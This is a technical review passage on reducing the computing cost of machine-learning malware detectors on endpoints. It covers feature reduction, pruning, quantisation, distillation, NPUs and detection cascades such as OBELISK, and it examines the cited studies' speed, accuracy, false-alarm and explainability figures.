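Engineers drop features by training a model on all of them, ranking them by how much the model relied on each, and training a new model on the top few hundred. In *Efficient Malware Detection with Optimized Learning on High-Dimensional Features*, Choudhary, Pawar and Haribhakta (2025) did this with 2,381 EMBER features and about 955,000 files, mostly from 2018 to 2020. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted sums. The table gives the accuracy of LightGBM's boosted trees.

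| Numbers given to the model | Selected features | PCA sums |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96.73% | 94.80% |
| 256 | 97.34% | 95.00% |
| 384 | 97.52% | 94.85% |

Feature selection did better than PCA because it uses the labels. PCA preserves whatever varies most between files, even if that has nothing to do with malware. It also saves no extraction time, since each component is a weighted sum of all the original features.

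Choudhary and colleagues didn't train a model on all 2,381 features for comparison. They cite an earlier detector that used 2,291 features and reached 97.65% on the 2018 EMBER files, against 97.25% for their own, so the loss may be small. They also didn't test their detector at a low false positive rate. Judging by its precision and catch rate, their best model flagged about 3% of harmless files, and about 8% of those in a small collection designed to test detectors against evasive malware.

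The results don't include the time per file, and dropping five sixths of the features doesn't make extraction six times as fast. If even one import feature remains, the scanner still has to find and read the import table. Engineers save that time only by dropping every feature that depends on the table.

Alotaibi and Frikha (2026), in *Enhancing Malware Detection Using Machine Learning Models on Static Features*, kept only EMBER2024's byte histogram, which needs no parsing. They trained three sets of boosted trees and used a fourth to combine their outputs. The system caught 84% of malware and flagged 4,151 of 42,046 harmless files, or 9.9%. At that rate, the organisation in the earlier example would get nearly 1,000 false alarms a day. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from limiting the training set to 200,000 files so that it would fit in 16 gigabytes of memory. They didn't measure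 how much extraction time the histogram saves.

Using fewer features can make a model easier to read, as when Daoudi and colleagues reduced DREBIN to 73 features for one collection of apps. It also reduces the computation some explanation methods need. By default, KernelSHAP samples 6,810 subsets for a model with 2,381 features, but 2,816 for one with 384. Removing near-duplicate features also keeps SHAP from splitting credit between them. But the remaining features must still be meaningful to an analyst. A list of 256 byte counts is short, but an analyst can do little with the finding that byte 139 was unusually common.

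### Compressing features with an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns the features into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the original features from that list. Training adjusts both networks to make the approximation closer. Engineers then discard the decoder and train a classifier on the encoder's output.

In the doctoral thesis *Detecting Binary Perturbation Using Advanced Machine Learning Techniques*, Ajayi (2026) compressed 2,381 features into 32 numbers. The table shows results on EMBER files. Its false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and catch rates, using the fact that half of the files were harmless.

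| Classifier | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, 32 numbers | False positive rate, all features | False positive rate, 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.5% | 94.2% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Boosted trees | 95.1% | 89.9% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | 89.0% | 78.7% | 12.4% | 26.3% |

For boosted trees, compression more than doubled the false alarms. All of these rates are far from what a product needs, and Ajayi didn't test a stricter threshold. The two file collections he used are also old, dating from 2018 to 2020.

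The thesis reports a 94% reduction in computing cost on EMBER, from 15,313 seconds to 854. That is the time to train and test the classifiers. It is a real saving for a vendor that retrains often, but it says little about latency on an endpoint, where the detector still has to extract all 2,381 features before the encoder can start. The encoder then adds work of its own. With layers of 256, 128 and 32 numbers, it needs

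2,381 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 32 ≈ 646,000 multiplications

whereas a large set of boosted trees needs about 10,000 simple tests. It also takes up about 2.6 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Compression therefore probably makes each check slightly slower. One of Ajayi's examples is also wrong. He writes that training a decision tree fell from 420 seconds to 45, but in his own table these are the times for a random forest and a decision tree, both using the compressed features.

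Compression seemed to help against attacks. When an attack altered the full features of EMBER files, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 93% to zero. When it instead altered the 32 numbers the features were compressed to, accuracy fell from 84% to 68%. However, the test changed these values directly, while a real attacker has to change the program itself and keep it working.

Each of the 32 compressed numbers mixes many features and has no name, so an analyst learns nothing from a report that number 17 raised the score. Ajayi suggests looking for correlations between the numbers and properties such as section entropy, but this would give each number only a rough label that hides most of the features in it. TreeSHAP can compute exact SHAP values for the 32 numbers but can't trace them back through the encoder to the original features. To explain the score in terms of those features,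 an engineer would have to treat the encoder and the trees as one model and use a slower method such as KernelSHAP.

### Using fewer or smaller trees

Training adds boosted trees one after another, so an engineer can stop early or remove the last trees from a finished model. The engineer has to set any limit on each tree's depth or number of leaves before training starts.

Joyce and colleagues copied the settings for their 500 trees, including a minimum of 100 training files per leaf, from an earlier benchmark, so nobody chose them to suit an endpoint. Each tree has up to 63 tests and 64 leaves, so the model has at most 63,500 of these items, which take up roughly a megabyte at 16 bytes each. Halving the number of trees would halve the memory, the already tiny scoring time and the time needed for TreeSHAP explanations. The faster explanations are the larger benefit, and shallower trees could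 reduce explanation time much more.

The effect on detection is harder to predict. In one of Ajayi's experiments, tuning the settings of boosted trees on EMBER raised accuracy from 95.2% to 98.1% and lowered the implied false positive rate from 4.9% to 1.6%. Choudhary and colleagues cite another study in which automatic tuning raised the catch rate from 86.8% to 90%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number or depth of the trees, but both suggest that a vendor should search for good settings before giving up accuracy to make the model smaller, because the defaults may be both wasteful and inaccurate.

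### Pruning a network

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network that seem to contribute little. Harang and Sanders (2023), in *Marvelous Minified Models*, tested it on a detector for PE files, with support from the security company Sophos. The network had five main layers of 512 to 1,024 units, or neurons. Their procedure repeated three steps:

1. Estimate how much damage the removal of each weight or neuron would do.
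2. Remove the least important 10% from each main layer.
3. Train the remaining network again on 3 million files.

Choosing what to remove turned out to be difficult. A well-known method from 1989, Optimal Brain Damage, estimates the rise in the network's error as

½ × curvature × weight²

where the curvature describes how sharply the error changes around the weight's current value. About a third of the estimates were negative, as though removing a weight would improve the network, and the method did worse than removing weights at random. Harang and Sanders got better results by replacing the curvature with its standard deviation across files. For light pruning, it was enough to remove the weights closest to zero.

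Removing individual weights doesn't normally make a detector faster or reduce its memory use. The software stores a layer's weights as a full table, so each removed weight becomes a zero that still takes up space and is still multiplied. The zeros do make the zipped file smaller, which helps a vendor that sends updates to millions of computers. Removing a whole neuron makes the table itself smaller. In this network, removing a neuron from the second layer also removes its 1,024 incoming and 512 outgoing weights.

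Harang and Sanders also trained smaller networks from scratch on the full 20 million files. These did clearly better than networks pruned by removing whole neurons, and about as well as networks pruned by removing single weights. They tested every version on 3 million newer files and, unlike most researchers in this field, compared catch rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The networks that started small kept their advantage in this test. They conclude that pruning is mainly useful for producing many sizes of one model without training each separately. They didn't measure latency.

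A different design can reduce computation more than pruning does. *MALITE* (2023) describes a network with 0.18 million parameters that needs 304 million multiplications per file, compared with 68,720 million for a version of MalConv. Part of the gap comes from input length, because the larger count corresponds to reading about 34 million bytes. At MalConv's usual limit of two million bytes, the ratio would be about 13 instead of 226. The small network was 99.47% accurate on Malimg, but that collection contains only malware, from different families, so the result doesn't measure false alarms.

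Pruning doesn't change the input features or their names. But the network is retrained after each round of pruning and may come to rely on different features, so engineers need to repeat any shortcut checks on the pruned version.

### Storing weights in 8 bits

Most software stores each weight in 32 bits. Quantisation reduces this, usually to 8 bits, which can represent only 256 different values. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, the software can multiply each by 127, round the result to a whole number and store that. It divides the stored number by 127 when it needs to use the weight.

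| Original weight | Multiplied by 127 | Stored as | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3137 | 39.84 | 40 | 0.3150 | 0.0013 |
| 0.8200 | 104.14 | 104 | 0.8189 | 0.0011 |
| −0.0020 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.0020 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes no weight by more than half a step, about 0.004, though very small weights become zero. Harang and Sanders's detector has 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 connections between its first two layers alone. Their weights take up 3.1 megabytes at 32 bits each and 0.8 megabytes at 8. Harang and Sanders used 16 bits, which halved the model's size with almost no effect on accuracy and worked better than any of their pruning methods.

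Smaller weights don't guarantee a faster model. *Taming the Security-Energy Paradox* (Sridhar and Malviya, 2026) compared 32-bit and 8-bit networks on two collections of Android apps.

| Collection and number of layers | Size, 32-bit | Size, 8-bit | Time, 32-bit | Time, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUANDROMD, 3 | 405 KB | 115 KB | 0.0240 ms | 0.0210 ms |
| TUANDROMD, 4 | 414 KB | 119 KB | 0.0220 ms | 0.0230 ms |
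| TUANDROMD, 5 | 416 KB | 120 KB | 0.0250 ms | 0.0260 ms |
| DREBIN, 3 | 379 KB | 109 KB | 0.0220 ms | 0.0280 ms |
| DREBIN, 4 | 388 KB | 112 KB | 0.0225 ms | 0.0260 ms |
| DREBIN, 5 | 390 KB | 114 KB | 0.0240 ms | 0.0275 ms |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the 8-bit network was slower in five of the six comparisons. Sridhar and Malviya emphasise the sixth, in which it was 14% faster. They also report energy savings, which they calculated from running times instead of measuring. By their figures, energy use fell for all three TUANDROMD networks but rose for all three DREBIN ones. The evidence is also thin because the collections had 4,465 and 7,249 apps, the DREBIN apps are more than ten years old, the phone was an emulator, and there was no test at a low false positive rate. Extracting features from an app takes so much longer than 0.02 milliseconds that no user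 would notice either a speedup or a slowdown.

Tests outside malware detection show that compression's effect on speed depends on the hardware and software. In *SIDE* (2026), a study of detecting faked sensor readings, 8-bit weights reduced a model from 554 to 185 kilobytes but raised the time for 3,569 checks from 11.3 to 18.5 seconds. One possible cause is that some software converts the weights back to a larger format before each multiplication, though the study didn't investigate this. But *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) reports 55% and 67% lower latency for 8-bit image models on small computers with Nvidia graphics chips.

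Quantisation can also shift every score slightly, which matters a lot at a strict threshold. *TamilEOT* (2026) reports on models that judge when a caller has finished speaking. One 8-bit version of the smaller model lost four percentage points of accuracy, but its AUC only fell from 0.904 to 0.899. The model still ranked the recordings almost as well, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. This version set the range of the network's intermediate results in advance, using 256 sample recordings. Those samples were too few for a larger model, whose AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.792. A version that reset the range for each recording lost almost nothing and ran about 38% faster.

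A malware detector might flag files that score above 0.980. If quantisation moves a common harmless program from 0.979 to 0.981, every customer who has that program gets a false alarm. A vendor therefore has to set the threshold again after quantisation, using enough harmless files to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or less. If quantisation lowers accuracy too much, engineers can simulate the rounding during training so that the network learns to tolerate it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says this can reduce the accuracy loss substantially.

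Rounding a detector's weights and intermediate results from 32 to 8 bits doesn't change the feature names, so an explanation of the 8-bit model is as readable as one of the original. The explanation should come from the 8-bit model because that model produced the verdict. Plain gradients work poorly on rounded values, so an engineer might explain the 32-bit version instead, but the two versions could give different verdicts on a file close to the threshold.

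### Distillation

In distillation, a small model, the student, learns from a large one, the teacher. The teacher scores all the training files, and the student learns to match both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. Training reduces the sum

α × difference from the labels + β × difference from the teacher

where engineers choose α and β.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the labels because they show which malicious files were easy for the teacher to classify and which were difficult. Most are so close to 0 or 1 that the differences between files are tiny, so engineers divide the teacher's raw totals by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. For example, totals of 4 and 8 for two malicious files give probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%. With a temperature of 4, the totals become 1 and 2 and the probabilities 73.1% and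 88.1%, so the student can easily learn that the second file is the clearer case.

A distilled student model is small and fast only because engineers gave it a small design, since distillation by itself changes neither size nor latency, as *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (2026) points out. Engineers can also use distillation to recover accuracy after pruning or quantisation. Distillation works with trees as well. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) describes a small set of boosted trees that learns from a larger one to recognise attacks on power grids.

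For malware, the most promising use of knowledge distillation is to avoid needing features that are slow to collect. The teacher in *Fast and Efficient Malware Detection with Joint Static and Dynamic Features* (2022) learns from both static and dynamic features, while the student receives only static ones. The vendor has to run the training files in a sandbox, but an endpoint can check a new file without running it. This could save minutes per file, whereas a smaller classifier saves a fraction of a millisecond. However, the student may gain little from the teacher, because Dambra and colleagues found that dynamic features added very little to static ones.

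A student model is usually less accurate than its teacher. In one example in *Large Models for Small Devices*, a group of four models recognised leaf diseases with 99.15% accuracy and their 8-bit student with 97.46%, so the student made about three times as many errors. A malware vendor would need to know how many of a student's extra errors were false alarms. It should also compare the student with an equally small model trained without a teacher, since Harang and Sanders's small networks did well without one.

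An explanation of the student describes the student, not the teacher it imitates. On an endpoint where the student makes the decision, Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply, because the imitation is the detector. A readable student could even be a good way to obtain a readable detector. The explanation becomes misleading if a vendor runs the teacher in its data centre and presents this as an explanation of the teacher's decisions, especially if the teacher's input included the program's behaviour and the student's didn't.

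### Graphics chips and neural processing units

Many new laptops contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for the multiplications in neural networks. It can run a model while the main processor does other work. Graphics chips can do the same, although games and video use them too.

CrowdStrike and Intel report using an Intel Core Ultra processor to test an experimental convolutional network that detects malicious scripts. Until then, CrowdStrike had run networks of this kind in its data centres because it considered them too demanding for endpoints.

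| | Main processor only | With the NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Highest processor load | 20% | under 1% |
| Average inference time, after the first run | 86 ms | 23 ms |
| Memory used | 1.07 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Size of the prepared model | 0.9 GB | 0.5 GB |

The NPU freed nearly all of the processor time but increased memory use by about 30%. The companies chose a large, unoptimised network as a stress test, and they warn that other models might show different ratios. Their timings leave out the work of turning a script into the network's input. If that took 50 milliseconds, the NPU would cut the total from 136 to 73 milliseconds, a reduction of less than half instead of nearly three quarters. Excluding the first run also makes both results look better, since an endpoint that checks scripts only occasionally may have to load the model each time. The companies didn't report how many malicious scripts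 the network caught or how many false alarms it raised.

Since then, companies have mostly described uses in data protection. In September 2025, Intel's Todd Cramer told the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) about a model that runs on a PC's graphics chip and classifies documents, so that security software can stop confidential ones from leaving the company. Cramer said it was more accurate than older tools based on fixed rules, but gave no figures. In August 2026, he said that the first Intel NPU model for CrowdStrike's data security product had been announced that year (Villamil, 2026, *On-device AI security moves below the OS in AI PCs*). That interview took place at a CrowdStrike conference for which the outlet was a paid media partner.

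CrowdStrike also described a small language model that runs on the NPU and comes with version 8.10 of its endpoint software, according to Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*. Intel (2026) promises threat detection and data protection "without impacting performance", which is a vendor's claim, not a measurement. An independent test would run the same detector on the same laptop with and without the NPU and include feature extraction, memory and battery use. The published figures for script detection cover only part of this and come from the companies that sell the chip and the software.

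Boosted trees would gain little from an NPU, because they consist of simple tests and feature extraction runs on the main processor. Byte-level networks could gain more. An NPU could also speed up explanations that run a network many times. KernelSHAP defaults to 2,248 runs when a file is divided into 100 pieces. For a network like the one for scripts, that would take a little over three minutes per explanation on the main processor and about 52 seconds on the NPU. This is far too slow to run on every file, but an analyst might wait for it after an alarm.

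## Sending only doubtful files to expensive checks

Emulating a program takes seconds and a sandbox run takes minutes, too long to do for every file a user opens. Detectors therefore use a cascade, a series of checks ordered from fastest to slowest in which only undecided files go on to the next check. In the most detailed public test, a cascade that let clearly harmless files skip the later checks was about ten times as fast as one that didn't and caught nearly as much malware, but it was easier to evade.

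### How vendors arrange their checks

Most cascades first check a file against an allowlist, which contains the hashes of known harmless files, and a blocklist, which contains signatures of known malware. A static model then scores the files that match neither list. Files with inconclusive scores go on to dynamic analysis or to larger models on the vendor's servers.

Besides its lightweight models, Microsoft Defender's local checks include rules, an emulator and a monitor for running programs, according to Microsoft. If the local checks can't settle a newly downloaded installer, the process continues in three steps:

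1. Defender sends metadata about the file, such as its hash, size, signer and download address. Microsoft's servers often return a verdict within milliseconds.
2. If the metadata isn't enough, Defender locks the file and uploads a copy.
3. Neural networks on the servers examine the whole file, which takes seconds, and the servers may also run it in a sandbox. Defender then allows or blocks the file.

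Defender does this only for files that came from the internet, according to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*. Microsoft says Defender holds a file for 10 seconds by default, and administrators can add up to 50 seconds. After that, the file can run even if no verdict has arrived.

Some analyses take longer than any user would wait. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) reports that Defender was blocking the new Bad Rabbit ransomware 14 minutes after first encountering it, based on a sandbox run. From then on, a hash lookup was enough to block it. A compute-heavy check can therefore be worthwhile even when it finishes too late for the first user, because every later user needs only a quick lookup.

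Kaspersky, another vendor, describes a cascade that runs entirely on the user's computer. Its first stage uses a similarity hash, which, unlike an ordinary hash, usually has the same value for files that differ only slightly. The detector computes this hash from features that need little processing, then looks up which training files had the same value. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes three outcomes:

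- If all the matching files were malicious, the detector flags the new file.
- If all of them were harmless, the scan ends.
- If they were mixed, the detector extracts more expensive features and usually applies a set of decision trees trained for that group.

Some mixed groups contain so many popular harmless programs that Kaspersky trains no classifier for them and relies on its other checks. For each remaining group, it trains a classifier on that group's malware and on harmless files from all groups, to reduce false alarms. Kaspersky says the first stage "drastically reduces" the number of files that need the features that take a lot of computation, but gives no figure.

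XProtect, the malware scanner built into Macs, relies mainly on YARA signatures stored on the computer. According to Apple's *Understand how XProtect works*, it checks an app when the user first opens it, when the app changes and when new signatures arrive. A separate engine looks for unknown malware by its behaviour, and Apple uses its findings to improve the signatures. Apple says that before XProtect scans a downloaded app, macOS verifies that the app comes from an identified developer and that Apple has checked it for known malicious content. Apple can therefore examine an app once before distribution, leaving less work for each Mac.

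### What leaves the computer, and what works offline

Sending metadata first saves time and protects privacy, since most files never need to leave the computer. Microsoft says that the metadata contains no personally identifiable information and that Defender hashes details such as file names, but its examples of this metadata include IP addresses and geographical location. By default, Defender automatically uploads programs and other file types that rarely contain personal data, but asks before uploading a file that probably contains some.

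CrowdStrike's endpoint software, called the sensor, uploads a file's features instead of the file itself. CrowdStrike (2022) can use these stored features to test how a new model would classify files, even those from customers who never share them. Because the sensors have already extracted the features, which is the slow step, it can score 500,000 sets of features per second and test a model on a very large number of files before release. If the test reveals a false alarm on a common program, CrowdStrike's servers can send the sensors an instruction to ignore it.

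Apple uploads a malware sample only if the user agrees.

A detector that depends on the vendor's servers must also work without them. With cloud protection turned off, Defender has only its local models and similar functions, and disconnecting the computer presumably has the same effect. In CrowdStrike's demonstration *How machine learning on the Falcon sensor provides better protection*, a disconnected computer blocked an altered malware file that no other listed antivirus engine recognised, and reported it after reconnecting. This shows that the sensor's model works without a connection, but one file in a vendor's demonstration is little evidence of detection rates.

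Relying on the cloud can also save memory. Kaspersky's cloud mode uses a smaller malware database and about half as much memory as the software needs with the full database, according to Kaspersky's *Enabling and disabling cloud mode for protection components*. If customers opt out of Kaspersky's cloud network, for example to keep information about their files private, the software downloads the full database and uses more memory.

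### One threshold or two

SLIFER, the detector Ponte and colleagues built in 2024, checks a file with signatures, then MalConv, then boosted trees, then emulation, and stops as soon as one stage classifies it as malicious. A correctly classified harmless file therefore goes through all four stages.

| Cascade | Mean time, malicious files | Mean time, harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| SLIFER without emulation | 0.11 s | 0.34 s |
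| SLIFER with emulation | 0.20 s | 6.3 s |

Malware takes little time because the early stages catch most of it. Harmless files take about 30 times as long, and they make up nearly all the files on a real computer. The 6.3-second figure is also uncertain. When Ponte and colleagues timed the stages separately, the times for harmless files added up to only about 3.3 seconds, and emulation times varied enormously from file to file.

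A second threshold lets harmless files leave early as well. If the static model's score is p, between 0 and 1, the rule is:

- pass the file as harmless if p ≤ δ
- block the file as malicious if p ≥ 1 − δ
- send it to the next stage if p is between these limits

δ (delta) is a small number that engineers choose. A larger δ settles more files early. The table applies three values of δ to five example scores.

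| Score | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.00316 | δ = 0.0373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Next stage | Harmless | Harmless |
| 0.02 | Next stage | Next stage | Harmless |
| 0.50 | Next stage | Next stage | Next stage |
| 0.97 | Next stage | Next stage | Malicious |
| 0.998 | Next stage | Malicious | Malicious |

The rule treats both kinds of error alike, although they have different consequences. If the static model wrongly blocks a popular program, no later stage can correct the mistake. If it wrongly passes a malicious file, a behaviour monitor may still stop the program once it runs. A vendor could set separate limits for blocking and passing files, and make the blocking limit stricter.

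### The average time per file

A cascade's average time is the sum of its stages' times, each multiplied by the share of files that reach that stage. With three stages:

average time = t₁ + r₂ × t₂ + r₃ × t₃

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the times for the stages, and r₂ and r₃ are the shares of files that reach the second and third.

In September 2026, Ponte and colleagues published the figures needed to test this formula, with a detector called OBELISK. OBELISK checks files with signatures first, then boosted trees with EMBER features, then the emulator and neural network from SLIFER. In its standard version, only a malicious verdict ends the process early. Signatures settle about 13% of the test files, so about 87% need feature extraction. The last stage correctly decides about 47% of the files. The signature time in the table is an assumption, since they give it only as hundredths of a second.

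| Stage | Share of files reaching it | Time per file | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 100% | about 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| EMBER features and trees | 87% | 0.26 s | 0.23 s |
| Emulation and neural network | 47% | 8.1 s | 3.81 s |
| **Total** | | | **about 4.1 s** |

This agrees with the reported average of at least 4 seconds. The true share of files reaching the emulator must be slightly higher than 47%, because that figure leaves out those the last stage misclassified.

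Emulation accounts for more than 90% of the total time, although fewer than half of the files reach it. Extracting features twice as fast would save about 0.11 seconds per file, and sending one percentage point fewer files to the emulator would save nearly as much, 0.08 seconds.

With two thresholds, the trees settle about 80% of the files. Signatures settle another 13%, which leaves at most about 7% for the emulator:

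0.05 + 0.87 × 0.26 + 0.07 × 8.1 ≈ 0.84 seconds

That is about five times as fast as the standard version. Ponte and colleagues put the difference at an order of magnitude, which would require only about 2% of files to reach the emulator. The two estimates are compatible because the published shares are rounded and vary with δ.

The saving should be larger on real computers. Harmless files made up 53% of OBELISK's test set but 99.9% of the 10,000 daily files in the earlier example. With one threshold and no allowlist, nearly all of those 10,000 files would go through emulation. Checking would average about 8.4 seconds per file, and emulation would take more than 22 hours of computer time a day. An allowlist that recognised 90% of the files would reduce the average to about 0.9 seconds, even with one threshold. An allowlist of common programs can therefore save as much time as a second threshold,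 and the two can be used together.

Files that reach the emulator also take longer than the average, at about 8.4 seconds in total, just under Defender's default limit of 10. Emulation times vary so much that many files would probably exceed that limit if a vendor ran this cascade while users waited.

### How false alarms add up

Every stage that can block a file adds its own false alarms, and later stages can't remove them. In the SLIFER tests, the boosted trees alone flagged 0.4% of harmless files in one collection and 0.3% in the other. The full cascade flagged 4.1% and 6.4%.

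The full cascade also caught more malware, but most of that gain may come from allowing more false positives. When Ponte and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to make the false positive rates similar, the cascade caught 92% of the malware in the second collection with a 6.1% false positive rate, while the trees alone caught 95% with a 7.1% rate. Lowering the threshold on the trees could therefore have achieved most of what SLIFER's extra stages added.

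Signatures set a minimum false positive rate, because a rule either matches or doesn't and has no threshold to adjust. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) found that public rules alone flagged about 0.9% of harmless files, including ordinary Python installers. In the example organisation, that would mean about 90 false alarms a day, however accurate the later stages were.

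The same study found that checking signatures first allows the model to be trained on fewer files, since it doesn't have to classify those that match a signature. Ponte and colleagues removed the matching files from the training set and trained boosted trees on the rest. At a false positive rate of 1%, the cascade with these trees did about as well as trees trained on all the files, and better on files collected three months later.

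For OBELISK, Ponte and colleagues discarded every rule that had flagged even one harmless training file. The remaining 236 rules raised almost no false alarms in the test. If nearly all the files they flagged were malicious, they caught roughly 28% of the malware, compared with 34% for the larger rule set on the same collection. Pruning a rule set seems to reduce detection only slightly, if the vendor has enough harmless files to identify the rules that cause false alarms.

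### OBELISK's 37 configurations

OBELISK tests whether filtering can save computing during training as well as during checks. Its training set contains 71,505 malicious and 28,707 harmless files, and its test set contains 17,495 malicious and 19,809 harmless files. The malware covers seven types, including ransomware and keyloggers. The training malware dates from January 2022 and the test malware from April 2022, but some of the harmless test files date from 2024.

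Ponte and colleagues compared four designs, which they call STND, OBV1, OBV2 and OBV3. The table uses descriptive names instead.

| Design | Thresholds for the trees | Files used to train the trees | Emulation reports used to train the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| Early exit | Two | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| Early exit, filtered trees | Two | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| Early exit, filtered throughout | Two | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 |

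Each early-exit design ran with 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.0373. Adding the standard design makes 37 configurations. The design with filtering throughout trains the network only on files that the signatures and trees leave undecided, so a larger δ means fewer training files.

Nearly all the training time saved comes from avoiding emulation. Producing 67,611 reports at 8.1 seconds each takes about 152 hours, while extracting features from all the training files takes about 7. Filtering only the trees' training files saves about an hour and a half. Filtering throughout, with the largest δ, reduces emulation to under 8 hours and total preparation time from about 159 hours to 13. These estimates exclude failed emulations and model training time, but they are consistent with the more than 100 hours that Ponte and colleagues report for the three designs without full filtering.

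The configuration that needed the least computing to train still caught about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. Among the early-exit versions, the catch rate fell when more files went to the emulator, because the network that reads the emulation reports is less accurate than the trees. Emulation also uses the most computing of any check. Sending it files that the trees have already classified with high confidence wastes time and can replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

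Ponte and colleagues give four recommendations.

| Situation | Recommended configuration | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single constraint dominates | Early exit, filtered throughout, δ = 0.00316 | Reasonable on every measure | Best on none |
| Little computing for training or checking | Early exit, filtered throughout, δ = 0.0373 | Fastest to train, among the fastest to check files | Weak against attacks |
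| Plenty of computing for training, little for checking | Early exit, δ = 0.00316 | Fast checks, nearly as robust as the standard design | More than 100 hours of training |
| Accuracy and robustness matter most, delay doesn't | Standard | Most accurate and most robust | At least 4 seconds per file |

Vendors of endpoint software usually have plenty of computing power in their data centres but little on their customers' laptops. The early-exit design with full training data looks like the best choice for them. They train the models once but run them on millions of computers, so saving a few days of training is rarely worth weaker protection.

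A product would probably detect less malware than OBELISK did in testing, because it would need a false positive rate well below 1%. Ponte and colleagues also set each configuration's final threshold on the test files, the practice that Nguyen and colleagues criticised, and left out files that the emulator or feature extractor couldn't process. Only 78,084 of the 100,212 training files produced a usable emulation report, so a product would need a policy for the many files that can't be processed. The comparison between configurations is more reliable than the individual detection rates, because these choices affected every configuration.

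### Why hard filtering helps attackers

Early exits make detection easier to evade. In the standard design, malware has to get past the signatures, the trees and the emulation network. With two thresholds, it can evade the whole cascade by getting past the signatures and scoring below δ. A larger δ makes this easier.

Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious files so that they still worked but were harder to recognise. They simulated attackers with four levels of knowledge, from knowing nothing about the detector to having full copies of its signatures and trees. They counted an attack on a file as successful if any of several altered versions got through.

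The standard design was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker, and filtering throughout was the least robust. Each early-exit design did best at an intermediate value of δ, probably because most files go to the weaker emulation network when δ is very small, and too many leave early when it is large. With δ at 0.00316, filtering throughout lowered the catch rate under attack by less than 10% on average compared with the standard design.

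Reducing the training data also weakened the last stage. With the largest δ, the emulation network had learned from only 3,373 reports and detected almost no altered malware that had passed the earlier stages. This weakness hardly showed on ordinary test files, because the trees had already classified most of them. A test without altered malware would therefore have made the configuration that used the least computing look almost as good as the one that used the most.

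Signatures worked better against attacks than their modest catch rate on ordinary files would suggest. In the standard design, they stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker didn't know the rules, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Many products store their signatures on users' computers, so vendors can't easily give customers readable rules without also letting attackers study them.

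Attacks also make the detector slower, even when it catches them. The alterations made files larger, which slowed feature extraction, and files that passed the first two stages required emulation. A file that would normally take a third of a second could take more than 8 seconds. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload a detector this way. A vendor that plans capacity from the average time on ordinary files could run short of computing power during an attack.

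The real loss of robustness could be larger than in these tests. All the attacks targeted the signatures and the trees, because Ponte and colleagues knew of no stable public tools for attacking the emulation stage. They expect their robustness figures to be optimistic.

### How the reason depends on the stage that decided

Different stages of a cascade can classify different files, so the explanation available for a result, and the work needed to produce that explanation, depend on which stage classified the file.

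| Stage that decided | Available reason | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | The file is identical to a known harmless file | None |
| Signature | The rule's name and the text or bytes that matched | Almost none |
| Boosted trees | The features that raised or lowered the score | A few milliseconds with TreeSHAP |
| Emulation network | The recorded actions and their estimated effect on the score | Further runs of the network, but no new emulation |
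| Vendor's servers | Whatever the vendor returns with the verdict | None on the endpoint |

A signature match is easy to interpret because the matching rule is the whole reason for the verdict. YARA rules can also include a description and an author, so an analyst can find out what the rule is supposed to detect. But the rule can still be wrong about the file. In the SLIFER tests, a rule named after the CryptoLocker ransomware matched some altered files only because an ordinary block of metadata appeared in them several times. An analyst who read only the rule's name would have thought the files belonged to that ransomware family.

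Kaspersky's similarity hashes provide a different kind of reason. Each hash in the database is linked to particular malware samples from the training set, so an analyst can look at the known malware that the new file resembles. Most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted such comparisons. If the file goes on to a group's decision trees, an explanation has to cover both the resemblance that put the file in that group and the features that led to the trees' verdict.

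A verdict from the emulation network takes more work to explain. The record of the program's actions is useful evidence, but it doesn't show which actions influenced the score. Finding that out requires a gradient method or many runs of the network, though these runs can reuse the existing report without emulating the program again. At most about 7% of files reach this stage in OBELISK's early-exit versions, so the cascade also limits how often anyone needs the slower explanations, even before the vendor decides which verdicts to explain.

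Cloud verdicts can leave the user with the least information. Microsoft's file-classification models return an instruction to Defender to allow or block the file. Microsoft's *What is a cloud security scan?* says that Defender holds unfamiliar programs, scripts and macros from the internet while the user waits. That explains why Defender chose the file for a scan, but not why the scan might find it malicious.

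A vendor can also override its own model. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it can be hard to understand why a model makes mistakes, and it corrects known false alarms through its servers. After such a correction, the product allows the file because CrowdStrike reviewed the detection and reversed it, but a feature attribution would still list reasons for calling the file malicious.

The reason for a verdict can change even if the file and the verdict stay the same. The first verdict on Bad Rabbit came from its behaviour in a sandbox. Later verdicts came only from finding its hash on a list. That reason is completely faithful to how the detector decided, but an analyst can't learn from it what the program does. A vendor can fix this with almost no extra resources by storing a link from each hash or signature to the analysis that produced it.

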